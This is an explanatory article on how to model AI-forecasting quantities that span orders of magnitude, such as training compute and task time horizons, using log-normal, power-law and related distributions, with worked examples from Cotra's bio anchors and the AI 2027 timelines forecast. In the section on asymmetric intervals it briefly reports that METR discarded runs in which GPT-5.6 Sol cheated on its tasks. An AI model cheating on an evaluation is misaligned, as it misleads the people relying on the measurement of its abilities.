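# Probability distributions for quantities spanning orders of magnitude in AI forecasting

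## Quantities that are uncertain by factors rather than amounts

A probability distribution describes the values an uncertain quantity might take and how likely each is. The most familiar is the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that people summarise as a central value plus or minus some amount. That summary does not work for many quantities in AI forecasting, because they cannot fall below zero and their plausible values differ by factors of a thousand or a million.

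The usual example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research organisation Epoch AI explains that forecasters favour it because it gives them something concrete to estimate in place of a vaguer question about when powerful systems will arrive.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model (roughly, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) with only the algorithms and architectures of 2020. She gave most weight to hypotheses in which the neural networks of the time are scaled up to about the computing power of a human brain. The medians for these hypotheses range from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. Her full distribution adds comparisons with a human lifetime, the genome and the whole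 of evolution, and according to Epoch AI it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

The width comes from multiplication. For the neural-network hypotheses, Cotra computes

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience, H is the "effective horizon" (roughly, how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether a change made the model better or worse), P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with P. If H turns out a thousand times larger, so does the total, whatever the other terms are. Cotra considers every value of H from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this one term accounts for more than seven factors of ten.

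### Where "plus or minus" fails

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster takes 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP as the ends of a 90% interval and fits a normal distribution to them. (Cotra does not do this, and her figures are medians of separate hypotheses.) The distribution has a mean of 5 × 10^37 and a standard deviation of 3 × 10^37, which implies a 5% chance that training takes a negative number of operations. About 86% of the probability lies between 10^37 and 10^38, and only about 4% lies between 10^31 and 10^37, a range of six factors of ten. The normal distribution therefore puts most of the probability near the top of the range, even though the forecaster had no firm view between 10^32 and 10^37.

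The same problem arises with much smaller spreads. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* (Limpert and Stahel, 2011) collects examples from published science, including a sample of insulin concentrations in rats with a mean of 296 and a standard deviation of 172 picomoles per litre. A normal distribution with those values puts 95% of the rats between −48 and 640, and gives 4% of them negative concentrations. For a quantity that cannot be negative, a standard deviation of more than half the mean is a warning sign, because the lower end of the normal distribution's 95% range then falls below zero.

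### Logarithms, medians and factors

Uncertainty in these quantities is better measured in ratios. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 100 is from 1,000. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), and the distance from a to b in OOMs is log10(b/a). A factor of two is about 0.3 OOM, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run on its own. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6,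 which Anthropic released in February 2026. The two differ by a factor of 1,440, or 3.2 orders of magnitude (OOM). On a linear axis ten centimetres long, with Opus 4.6 at the far end, GPT-3.5 would be less than a tenth of a millimetre from zero.

On a log scale, an error that multiplies every value by the same factor shifts a trend line up or down without changing its slope. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

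Equal steps on a log scale of task length are equal ratios, but not necessarily equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are one order of magnitude. A distribution that is symmetrical in the logarithm of task length need not be symmetrical in difficulty. Fithian recommends checking the relation again as benchmarks add longer tasks, and METR's benchmark has since added some. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities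 are improving rapidly* (2026), adds tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original suite.

Some summaries of a distribution, such as quantiles, carry over directly when values are converted to logarithms, but others do not. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. The 5% quantile has 5% below it, and the median has half. Taking logarithms keeps values in the same order, so the chance that X is below x equals the chance that log X is below log x. If the median of the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP is 34, the median compute is 10^34 FLOP.

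Different kinds of average can give very different results when guesses span orders of magnitude. Guesses of 10, 100 and 10,000 have a median of 100 and an arithmetic mean of 3,370, almost all of which comes from the largest guess. The geometric mean averages the logarithms (1, 2 and 4, which average 2.33) and converts the result back, giving about 215. METR combines human completion times this way, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours average two hours, rather than the arithmetic mean of two and a half. When a distribution is symmetrical on the log scale, its geometric mean equals its median.

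A multiplicative interval is like a "plus or minus" interval, but it multiplies and divides the median by the same factor, so 100 ×/÷ 10 runs from 10 to 1,000. Limpert and Stahel, who read the sign as "times-divide", illustrate it with a population of a million bacteria. One more round of cell division would give two million and one fewer would give half a million, so the interval is one million ×/÷ 2. They also redescribe the rats' insulin using a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. This gives 256 ×/÷ 1.71 for the middle two-thirds of animals and 87 to 753 for 95% of them, so the intervals no longer include negative values.

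An interval can be asymmetric even when measured in ratios. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained a time horizon of 71 hours after discarding the runs in which the model cheated, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The lower end is a factor of 5.5 below the estimate and the upper end is a factor of 160 above it, so a single ×/÷ factor would misdescribe the interval, as would a single ±. METR does not consider any of its figures for that model robust.

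### One distribution, two curves

Most people see distributions as probability density curves, which can mislead when the scale changes. Density is probability per unit, so the shape of the curve depends on the unit. For example, a quantity between 1 and 1,000 might have the same probability in every order of magnitude (a log-uniform distribution).

| Range | Probability | Average density per unit | Density per OOM |
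|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1/3 | 0.037 | 0.33 |
| 10 to 100 | 1/3 | 0.0037 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1/3 | 0.00037 | 0.33 |

The distribution's density is flat on a log scale, but on the ordinary scale it peaks at 1 and is a thousand times lower at 1,000. The two densities are related by g(y) = f(x) × x × ln 10, where y = log10 x, f is the density per unit and g is the density per order of magnitude (OOM). The factor of x is there because a small step on the log scale covers more units when x is larger.

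Both curves have the same quantiles, with 1.4 at 5%, 31.6 at the median and 708 at 95%. The arithmetic mean is 145, and 72% of the probability lies below that mean. A forecaster who gives a "most likely value" for training compute must therefore name the scale for it to mean anything, but can avoid the problem by giving quantiles instead.

### Heavy tails and power laws

The upper tail of a distribution covers very large values. A tail is heavy if P(X > x), the chance of exceeding x, falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(cx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive c. A power-law tail meets a stricter condition, which is that P(X > x) is close to C × x^(−α) for large x, where C and α are positive constants.

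Three distributions with a median of 1 can give very different chances of large values. If the quantity is exponential, the chance of exceeding 10 is 0.1%, and the chance of exceeding 100 is below one in 10^30. If its logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chances of exceeding 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 16%, 2.3%, 0.13% and 0.003%, so the chance falls by a factor of 7, then 17, then 43. If it follows a power law with α = 1, the chance falls by a factor of 10 at every tenfold step.

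The log-normal has a heavy tail but not a power-law tail. Its mean and variance are always finite, whereas a power law has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less and an infinite variance when α is 2 or less. Writers sometimes use "fat tail" for any heavy tail and sometimes only for a power law, which hides a distinction that matters a great deal when averaging over outcomes. "Heavy" describes the tail on the ordinary scale. Taking logarithms turns a log-normal tail into the thin tail of a normal distribution and a power-law tail into an exponential one.

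### Four things called "the distribution"

"The distribution" of compute or of time horizons may mean a belief about one unknown number, the spread of values across a population, the future value of a trend, or a waiting time. Any of these may call for a log scale at some stage. But a good reason for giving one of them a certain shape seldom applies to another, and each needs its own test.

Cotra's distribution expresses her belief about a single number, the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The spread reflects her ignorance rather than variation in the world, so she has no sample to fit and argues instead from brains, evolution and the behaviour of existing networks. Her estimate is hard to test because algorithms will have changed by the time anyone trains such a model. Her related assumptions are easier to check against later evidence. Astral Codex Ten's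 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a finding that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That finding affects her dates far more than her range of 10^31 to 10^38.

Training compute varies across released models, so a researcher can collect the values and compare a proposed distribution with them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds, using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Even with that many models, Kumar and Manning found it unclear which standard distribution fit, if any, so they instead extrapolated how developers divide their compute between large and small models. Limpert and Stahel warn that only large samples can distinguish between candidate distributions. The sample must also represent the population, but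 the database Kumar and Manning used includes only notable models, so many small ones are missing. Their main forecast, 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 with 90% confidence, comes from a distribution over a future count, and the shape of that distribution need not resemble the spread of compute across models.

The time horizon of the best model two years from now is uncertain because we don't know exactly where the trend stands today, how fast it is rising, or whether it will continue. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, the time horizon would double six times in two years, growing by a factor of 64. As an illustration, a doubling time of three months would give a factor of 256, and five months would give 28, so a two-month difference in doubling time produces a ninefold difference in the forecast. A hindcast is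 a better guide to that spread than the differences among models on the market today, which don't measure it. In a hindcast, forecasters make the forecast as if from a past date, using only what people knew then, and check how far off it was.

Uncertainty about when a quantity will cross a threshold can again be stated as plus or minus some number of years. Kumar and Manning cite growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. At a steady 4.5 times a year, compute grows by seven orders of magnitude in just under eleven years, so a ten-million-fold uncertainty in the compute required becomes an uncertainty of about eleven years in the date.

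A forecast of a waiting time must allow for the possibility that the event never happens. Cotra gave about 10% to the possibility that the compute requirement exceeds even her evolution-based hypothesis, and assumed that in this case no transformative AI would arrive this century. A bell curve over years can't represent that 10%, because it has no date attached. A forecast can also be tested before the event happens. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and wrote that, absent a deliberate slowdown, it would be surprising but not shocking to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Each month without such a system rules out some of the early dates in a forecast like this, so a fair test has to include waits that are still running as well as those that have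 ended.

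## The log-normal distribution and how to build one from an interval

A forecaster who gives an interval for one of these quantities must also choose how to distribute probability inside and outside it. The log-normal is the most common choice because two numbers determine it and it assigns no probability to negative values. It also has a theoretical justification, but that justification applies to fewer forecasts than the distribution's popularity suggests.

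### Why multiplying factors gives a log-normal

Suppose X is the product of n independent positive factors, Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₙ. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln X = ln Y₁ + ln Y₂ + … + ln Yₙ

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities with the same distribution and a finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the shape of that distribution. If X is the product of n independent factors, each distributed as Y, then ln X is the sum of their logarithms. If ln Y has mean m and standard deviation s, then for large n, ln X is approximately normal with mean μ = nm and standard deviation σ = s√n, so X is approximately log-normal. The log-spread σ is in natural-log units, and dividing it by ln 10 (about 2.303) converts it to orders of magnitude (OOM).

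The product of ten independent factors, each equally likely to be 2 or ½, has a median of 1 and a σ of √10 × ln 2 = 2.19, or 0.95 OOM. A log-normal with the same median and σ puts 65.7% of the probability between 1/8 and 8, almost exactly matching the true figure of 65.6%. It fits the tails less well, and its mean is 11.0, while the exact mean is 1.25^10 = 9.3. With 100 factors, the log-normal fits the middle even better, but its mean is 5.5 times too high, because the mean depends on rare products in which nearly every factor is large.

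A log-normal also arises when a quantity depends exponentially on a normally distributed variable. In *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou study electric currents that leak through very thin insulating barriers. The current depends exponentially on properties of the barrier such as its thickness, so small, normally distributed variations in those properties produce large, log-normally distributed variations in the current. Likewise, if compute grows as e^(gt) and a forecaster's belief about the growth rate g is normal, the belief about compute at a fixed time t is log-normal.

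### When the justification fails

Cotra's formula for training compute multiplies only four terms, and one of them, the effective horizon, spans more than seven orders of magnitude. The central limit theorem therefore doesn't justify expecting the product to be log-normal. The widest term dominates the sum of logarithms, so the distribution of the sum has almost the same shape as the distribution of that term's logarithm. If every order of magnitude of the horizon is equally likely, the compute estimate will have a broad, flat top on a log scale rather than a bell shape.

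Seven factors can also be too few for their product to be approximately log-normal. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) multiply seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. Their distribution for one factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, is concentrated near 1 but also extends down through tens of orders of magnitude. Their final distribution looks like a mixture of two normal curves on a log scale, which they attribute to this factor.

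Shared causes among the factors can also keep the product from approaching a log-normal. In the extreme case, all n factors always equal the same variable Y, so X = Y^n and ln X = n × ln Y. The distribution of ln X then has the same shape as that of ln Y but is n times as wide. Adding factors brings it no closer to a normal distribution, and its spread grows in proportion to n, rather than √n as it would with independent factors.

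For most AI forecasts, the log-normal is a convenient assumption that the theorem doesn't guarantee. A forecaster who uses it should be able to say what it implies, especially outside the interval it was built from.

### Median, mean and mode

The standard summaries of a log-normal are

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

where the mode is the peak of the density per unit. Changing the units, say from hours to years, changes μ and leaves σ alone. As σ grows with μ fixed, Romeo and colleagues note, the mode and the mean move rapidly away from the median in opposite directions. The table gives illustrative values.

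| Log-spread | 90% interval | Mode ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Probability below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | ×/÷ 6.6 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 72% |
| 1 OOM | ×/÷ 44 | 0.005 | 14 | 88% |
| 2 OOM | ×/÷ 1,950 | 6 × 10^−10 | 40,000 | 99% |

The ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), so doubling the log-spread σ raises the ratio to its fourth power. Half of the mean comes from values above e^(μ + σ²), and the probability of exceeding that value is only 1 − Φ(σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a log-spread of 1 OOM, the top 1% of outcomes account for half of the mean.

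The mean can be far larger than the median. Koolen's *Concentration Occurs on the Log-scale* describes a betting game in which the player starts with $1 and each round multiplies the stake by a random factor. The expected payoff is about $3 million, but the chance of finishing with at least the original dollar is about one in 27,000.

### From an interval to the two parameters

Given an interval from a to b and the probability it should contain, the recipe is

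μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = ln(b/a) / (2z)

where z is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution to the end of the interval. It is 1.282 for an 80% interval and 1.645 for a 90% interval. Averaging the logarithms makes the median √(ab), the geometric mean of the two ends.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built most of the inputs to *Timelines Forecast* this way. The forecast accompanies the scenario *AI 2027* and estimates when a leading company will develop a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. (They replaced the model in December 2025.) One input is the time horizon such a system would need, at an 80% success rate, if METR's test set were extended to longer tasks. Lifland put it at 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years.

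The interval ratio is 1,200 × 12 = 14,400. Its square root is 120, so the median is 120 months, or 10 years, as stated. The log-spread is

σ = ln(14,400) / (2 × 1.2816) = 9.575 / 2.563 = 3.736

or 1.62 OOM. The mean is 10 × e^(3.736²/2), which is about 10,700 years. The forecast counts only working time, with 160 hours to the month and 2,000 to the year. Twelve and a half such months make a year, which moves the median to 9.8 years and σ to 3.75, too little to matter.

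In those working hours, the distribution's mode, or "most likely" requirement, is a task of about one minute, while its median is 10 years and its mean is 10,700 years. Lifland and Jurkovic took the 80% horizon at the time of writing to be 15 minutes, so AI had already met the requirement at the mode. The log-normal puts only about 0.1% of its probability below 15 minutes, so the low mode doesn't harm the forecast, but it would be a poor single estimate of the requirement.

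The stated probability of the interval matters as much as its ends. If a reader mistook the 80% interval for a 90% one, σ would fall to 2.91, the median would stay at 10 years and the mean would drop from 10,700 years to about 690. A very wide interval is a warning sign, because the mean of a log-normal lies above the interval's upper end whenever σ exceeds 2z. This happens once the ratio of the interval's ends passes about 710 for an 80% interval, or about 50,000 for a 90% interval. Jurkovic's own interval for the same input, 16 to 4,000 working hours, has a ratio of 250, and its mean of about 2,600 hours is well below the upper end.

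### What the mean is good for

Half of Lifland's 10,700-year mean comes from requirements above 11.5 million years, which have a probability of about one in 11,000 under the distribution. He expressed no opinion about requirements that long. They are included because the log-normal formula extends the curve beyond 1,200 years. A different curve with the same median and interval could have a much smaller mean. For example, treating every requirement above 1,200 years as exactly 1,200 lowers the mean to about 200 years without changing the median.

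The forecast doesn't need the mean, because it counts how many times the time horizon must double. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings, and going on to 1,200 years takes only 6.9 more. A number of doublings is a logarithm, so its average over the distribution is the number needed to reach the median.

A decision does depend on the mean when the cost or benefit is proportional to the quantity itself. Suppose a funder commits to paying for 1,000 independent projects, each with a median cost of $1 million and a log-spread of 0.5 OOM. A budget based on the median would be $1 billion, but the expected total is $1.9 billion, and with that many projects the actual total will probably be close to the expected one. The mean also matters for a single large harm if nothing limits its size.

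Most real costs have a limit. For example, a developer who discovers that a training run would cost more than the company is worth will abandon it. The relevant figure is then the mean of the capped cost, which depends much less on the far tail. If a decision depends on an uncapped mean, a forecaster should calculate it using more than one kind of tail before relying on it.

### Any two numbers fix the third

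A log-normal is symmetrical on the log scale, so the ratio of the upper end to the median equals the ratio of the median to the lower end. Lifland's median of 10 years is 120 times his lower end of one month. Once he had chosen those two numbers, the upper end had to be 120 × 10 = 1,200 years. A forecaster who wanted to keep the 10-year median but thought anything above 100 years was absurd would have to raise the lower end to one year.

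Lifland defended the 1,200 years. He conceded that it sounds high, but thought there might be very large gaps between METR's tasks and real work, or between the people METR timed and the best engineers. For a related input, the time horizon needed on real work tasks, he gave 6 months with an interval from 1 week to 12 years, and wrote that he would have liked an even fatter right tail. A log-normal must have the same width on both sides on a log scale, so its upper tail can be longer or shorter than a forecaster wants.

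Comparing the stated median with √(ab) shows whether a log-normal fits what a forecaster believes. Lifland and Jurkovic also report estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. For the time AI would need to learn to work without external feedback, these forecasters gave a median of 18.3 months and an 80% interval from 1.7 to 58 months. Here √(ab) is 9.9 months, so a log-normal built from the interval alone would cut their median almost in half.

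One fix is to use a separate log-spread, σ, for each side, ln(median/a)/z below the median and ln(b/median)/z above it. For the FutureSearch estimate, σ is 1.85 below the median and 0.90 above it. The resulting distribution matches the median and both ends of the interval, but its density jumps at the median.

Another fix works for quantities whose minimum isn't zero. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. An ordinary log-normal fitted to that interval has a median of 10 and gives a 1.7% chance that the multiplier is below 1, meaning that superhuman coders would slow research down. The model instead subtracts 1 from both ends, fits a log-normal to the interval from 1.5 to 39, and adds the 1 back. The median becomes 8.6, close to Lifland's 8.5, and the multiplier can't fall below 1.

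### Multiplying uncertain factors

The product of independent log-normals is itself log-normal. The medians multiply and the variances of the logarithms add. If two factors have intervals of the same probability that reach w₁ and w₂ orders of magnitude either side of the median, their product has an interval that reaches

w = √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)

where ρ is the correlation between their logarithms. As an illustration, take two factors that are each ×/÷ 10 at 90%, so w₁ = w₂ = 1.

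| Correlation | Reach of the product's 90% interval | Written as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 OOM | ×/÷ 26 |
| 0.7 | 1.84 OOM | ×/÷ 70 |
| 1 | 2 OOM | ×/÷ 100 |

Multiplying the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together gives ×/÷ 100, which is correct only if the factors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, this is far too wide for a 90% interval, because the two factors are rarely both near the same end. The error grows with the number of factors. Seven independent factors of ×/÷ 10 give ×/÷ 440, whereas multiplying the ends gives ×/÷ 10 million.

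Because the widths are squared, the widest factor also largely determines the width of the product. If one factor is known to ×/÷ 1,000 and an independent one to ×/÷ 10, their product is known to ×/÷ 1,450. Learning the narrower factor exactly would only reduce this to ×/÷ 1,000, so research effort is better spent on the wider one.

The rule can also be used backwards, to infer an adjustment from the distributions before and after it. Lifland moved from a 6-month requirement on real work to a 10-year requirement on METR's tasks, and the log-spread rose from 1.08 to 1.63 OOM in working hours. If the adjustment is an independent log-normal factor, it has a median of 20 and a log-spread of √(1.63² − 1.08²) = 1.22 OOM. Its 80% interval is 20 ×/÷ 36, or about 0.55 to 720. Lifland's reasons for a higher requirement were that METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback and that the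 people METR timed were not always experts. His reason for a lower one was that some of the tasks have unrealistically strict scoring. It is easier to argue about whether the reasons for a higher requirement could justify a factor of 720 than about whether a task could take 1,200 years, because the first question is narrower.

Correlation is harder to estimate than width because it requires a view about causes. A forecaster who suspects that the brain is a poor guide to AI might adjust both the computation per second and the number of parameters in Cotra's formula, which makes those terms correlated. Correlation does not always change the result much. Sandberg and colleagues tested two things that could link the chances of life on different planets, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found a modest effect on their result.

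### What multiplying point estimates leaves out

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the vast number of stars, which seems to make other civilisations almost certain, and the lack of any sign of them. The argument usually uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime of a detectable civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from using a single number for each factor.

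"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. Drawing the factors at random instead left 21.45% of the simulated galaxies empty.

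The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. So point estimates can get the average right and still miss the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude. The average of 100 combines many draws with almost no civilisations and a few with thousands. The median, calculated directly, is about 9.

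For the actual Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave log-uniform distributions to six of the factors. For the origin of life, they used a log-normal rate with a median of one event per habitable planet and a log-spread of 50 orders of magnitude. The expected number of civilisations in the galaxy then has a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of being below one.

Multiplying medians instead of means gives the exact median of the product when the factors are independent log-normals. With these distributions, however, the medians of the seven factors multiply to about 2,000, which is some 6,000 times the true median. The error arises because the distribution for the fraction of planets with life has an enormous lower tail and, since the fraction can't exceed 1, no upper tail to balance it. The product is therefore usually much smaller than the medians suggest.

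The 52% depends heavily on a judgement about the origin of life. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the distribution for that one factor gives a 41% chance of fewer than one expected civilisation. Someone who thinks 50 orders of magnitude is too wide a range could reasonably reject the 52%. The paper's second method avoids that judgement by randomly recombining published estimates of each factor, which gives a median of 100 civilisations and a 30% chance of fewer than one. Those estimates probably share some of the same optimism, and 30% is still far higher than 10^−44.

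An AI forecaster who multiplies best guesses for training compute makes the same mistake and wrongly rules out early dates. Suppose the result is 10^34 FLOP and the largest affordable run is 10^31 FLOP. The point estimate implies that the run will certainly fall short. But if the forecaster's uncertainty is log-normal, with a median of 10^34 FLOP and a log-spread of 2 OOM, the run has a 6.7% chance of being large enough.

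### Adding uncertain terms

Sums are less convenient, because the sum of log-normals is not log-normal and has no exact formula. Romeo and colleagues illustrate how sums behave with three draws from a distribution. If the distribution is narrow, the draws are all close to the mean and each contributes about a third of the total. If it is broad, one draw is probably much larger than the others, and the total roughly equals that draw.

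When two values are drawn independently from Lifland's 10-year distribution, the larger is typically about 35 times the smaller. In two-thirds of such pairs, the larger is more than ten times the smaller and so makes up over 90% of their sum.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts from an AI that has mastered a benchmark of research tasks and adds up the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working more cheaply. Lifland gives six of the gaps log-normal distributions, with medians that add up to about 25 months and means that add up to about 68 months. The means add up to the mean of the total whatever the correlation between the gaps, but the medians add up to the median of the total only if the gaps are perfectly correlated. With any weaker correlation, the median total for the six gaps is above 25 months, because there are six chances for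 a gap to turn out long.

In practice, a computer estimates the sum's distribution by simulation. It draws a value for every term, adds them, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the totals to read off the quantiles. So that gaps tend to be long or short together, Lifland and Jurkovic first draw normal values with a correlation of 0.7. They convert each value to a percentile, then take that percentile of the corresponding gap's distribution. The method works for any combination of distributions, including ones that are not log-normal.

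Simulated means need more care than simulated quantiles. In the teaching exercise *Random multiplicative processes*, the most probable outcomes dominate a short simulation. With more trials, rare large values make the average jump, and it settles only after the simulation has sampled enough of them. Romeo and colleagues show that for a log-normal, the number of draws must be well above e^(σ²) − 1 before averages behave normally. This value is about 200 for a log-spread of 1 OOM and over a million for Lifland's 10-year input.

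With 5,000 draws, the median of that input has a standard error of about 7%. Estimating the mean to within 10% would take more than 100 million draws. Lifland used 5,000 simulations to measure the effect of each later change to the model. He reported these effects as shifts in the median and cautioned that they were not precise to within a month or two.

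## Alternatives with heavier and lighter tails

A forecaster who gives a 90% interval leaves 10% of the probability outside it, usually without saying how far out that probability extends. Fitting a log-normal to the interval determines how the 10% is spread. Other families with the same median and interval can give probabilities of an extreme value that differ by a factor of 50. Many of them also have an infinite mean.

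### The main families

In the table below, m is the median and r = x/m, so r = 100 means a value 100 times the median.

| Family | P(X > x), for x above the median | When the mean is finite |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, from a to b | ln(b/x) / ln(b/a) | Always |
| Log-normal | 1 − Φ(ln r / σ) | Always |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + r^β) | If β > 1 |
| Log-Laplace | ½ × r^(−α) | If α > 1 |
| Pareto, from k upwards | (k/x)^α | If α > 1 |
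| Log-Student-t | 1 − T(ln r / s) | Never |

The log-uniform has the lightest tail, because it assigns no probability to values above its upper bound, b. It arises when a quantity grows at a steady exponential rate and is observed at a random time. It suits a forecaster who can defend two bounds but has no view about where the value lies between them.

The log-logistic distribution resembles the log-normal near the median. It is defined by having odds of r^β to one against exceeding x, where r is x divided by the median. Each further order of magnitude (OOM) therefore multiplies those odds by the same factor, 10^β. For example, an exponential waiting time follows a log-logistic distribution with β = 1 if its rate is unknown and itself exponentially distributed.

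The log-Laplace, or double Pareto, distribution consists of two power laws that meet at the median. A Pareto distribution has only the upper power law, and its density is highest at its minimum. It can therefore describe the top of a population, but not a belief with long tails on both sides of the median.

In the last row, T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. With one degree of freedom the curve is a Cauchy distribution, which makes the quantity itself log-Cauchy, and with very many it is almost normal.

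The last column of the table follows from the fact that the mean of a positive quantity equals the area under P(X > x). If this probability falls as x^(−α), each order of magnitude adds 10^(1−α) times as much area as the one before. The total is finite when α = 2, because each adds a tenth as much, and infinite when α = 0.5, because each adds about three times as much. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power of x, so its mean is finite however large σ is. A log-Student-t tail falls only as a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x, so its mean is infinite however small s is.

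### From a log-normal to a power law

Multiplying many independent factors gives a log-normal, but only if the process is unconstrained and runs for a fixed number of steps. Mitzenmacher (2004), in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, shows that seemingly trivial changes to the process give a power law instead. He thinks this similarity is why researchers have argued for decades about which of the two distributions fits data on incomes, city sizes and computer files.

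One such change is a floor. The economist Champernowne modelled incomes that rise or fall by random factors but never drop below a minimum, m. In Mitzenmacher's version, an income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 at each step, except that incomes in the lowest class stay there instead of halving. Number the classes upwards, so that each covers incomes twice as large as the class below. Once the population has settled, as many people must move up from class k to class k + 1 as move down:

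(share in class k) × 1/3 = (share in class k + 1) × 2/3

Each class therefore holds half as many people as the one below it. Doubling the income halves the number of people who have at least that much, so P(X ≥ x) = m/x at the class boundaries. This is a power law with α = 1, and its mean is infinite.

Without the floor, the same rule gives an approximately log-normal distribution whose median shrinks by about 21% a step while its log-spread keeps growing. With the floor, the probabilities of moving up and down determine α. A 30% chance of doubling gives an α of 1.22 and a finite mean, while a 35% chance gives an α of 0.89 and an infinite mean.

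The other change is to stop the process at a random time. Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, and a forecaster wants to know how large it will be when some event happens. If the event has a constant chance per year and an average wait of five years, then

P(run exceeds r times today's) = P(wait exceeds ln r / ln 4.5 years) = r^(−0.13)

The chance of a long wait falls exponentially with time, but the run grows exponentially with time, and the two combine into a power law. Its mean is infinite unless the average wait is under eight months. (The growth couldn't continue for ever, which matters below.)

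This example assumes steady growth, but if the growth is random, the result is the log-Laplace. Mitzenmacher takes a process whose logarithm has mean 0 and variance t after time t, and stops it at an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/λ. The result has a power-law tail on each side of the median, with α = √(2λ). Huberman and Adamic used this mechanism to explain the number of pages on websites. The web was growing exponentially, so most sites were young, and the few old ones had been through many more rounds of growth.

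Processes that don't look multiplicative can also produce power laws. If new web pages tend to link to pages that already have many links, the number of links per page follows a power law. Word frequencies also follow one when a monkey hits keys at random, because the number of possible words grows exponentially with length while the probability of each word falls exponentially. Mitzenmacher concludes that a compelling mechanism for a power law doesn't rule out a simpler one. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

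These arguments apply to populations, or to quantities that grow by random factors, but not directly to a belief about one fixed number, such as the compute a task requires. A belief can still come to have a heavy tail in a similar way when the forecaster doesn't know σ. If the variance of ln X has an exponential distribution, averaging over the possible log-normals again gives the log-Laplace. If the forecaster estimates the variance from a few past values, the average is a log-Student-t, with three degrees of freedom for four past values.

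A log-normal's mean rises so steeply with σ² that small chances of a very large σ can dominate the average. Uncertainty about σ can therefore make the overall mean infinite.

### One interval, five tails

An illustrative forecast has a median of 10^28 FLOP and a 90% interval of ×/÷ 100, from 10^26 to 10^30. The upper end of the interval is 2 OOM above the median, with 5% of the probability beyond it. For each family, that 5% determines the spread, which then gives the chance that the true value exceeds 10^32, 4 OOM above the median.

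- Log-normal: 2 OOM is 1.645 standard deviations, so 4 OOM is 3.29. The chance of exceeding that is 0.05%.
- Log-logistic: the odds against exceeding 10^30 are 19 to 1. Doubling the distance squares them, to 361 to 1, which is 0.28%.
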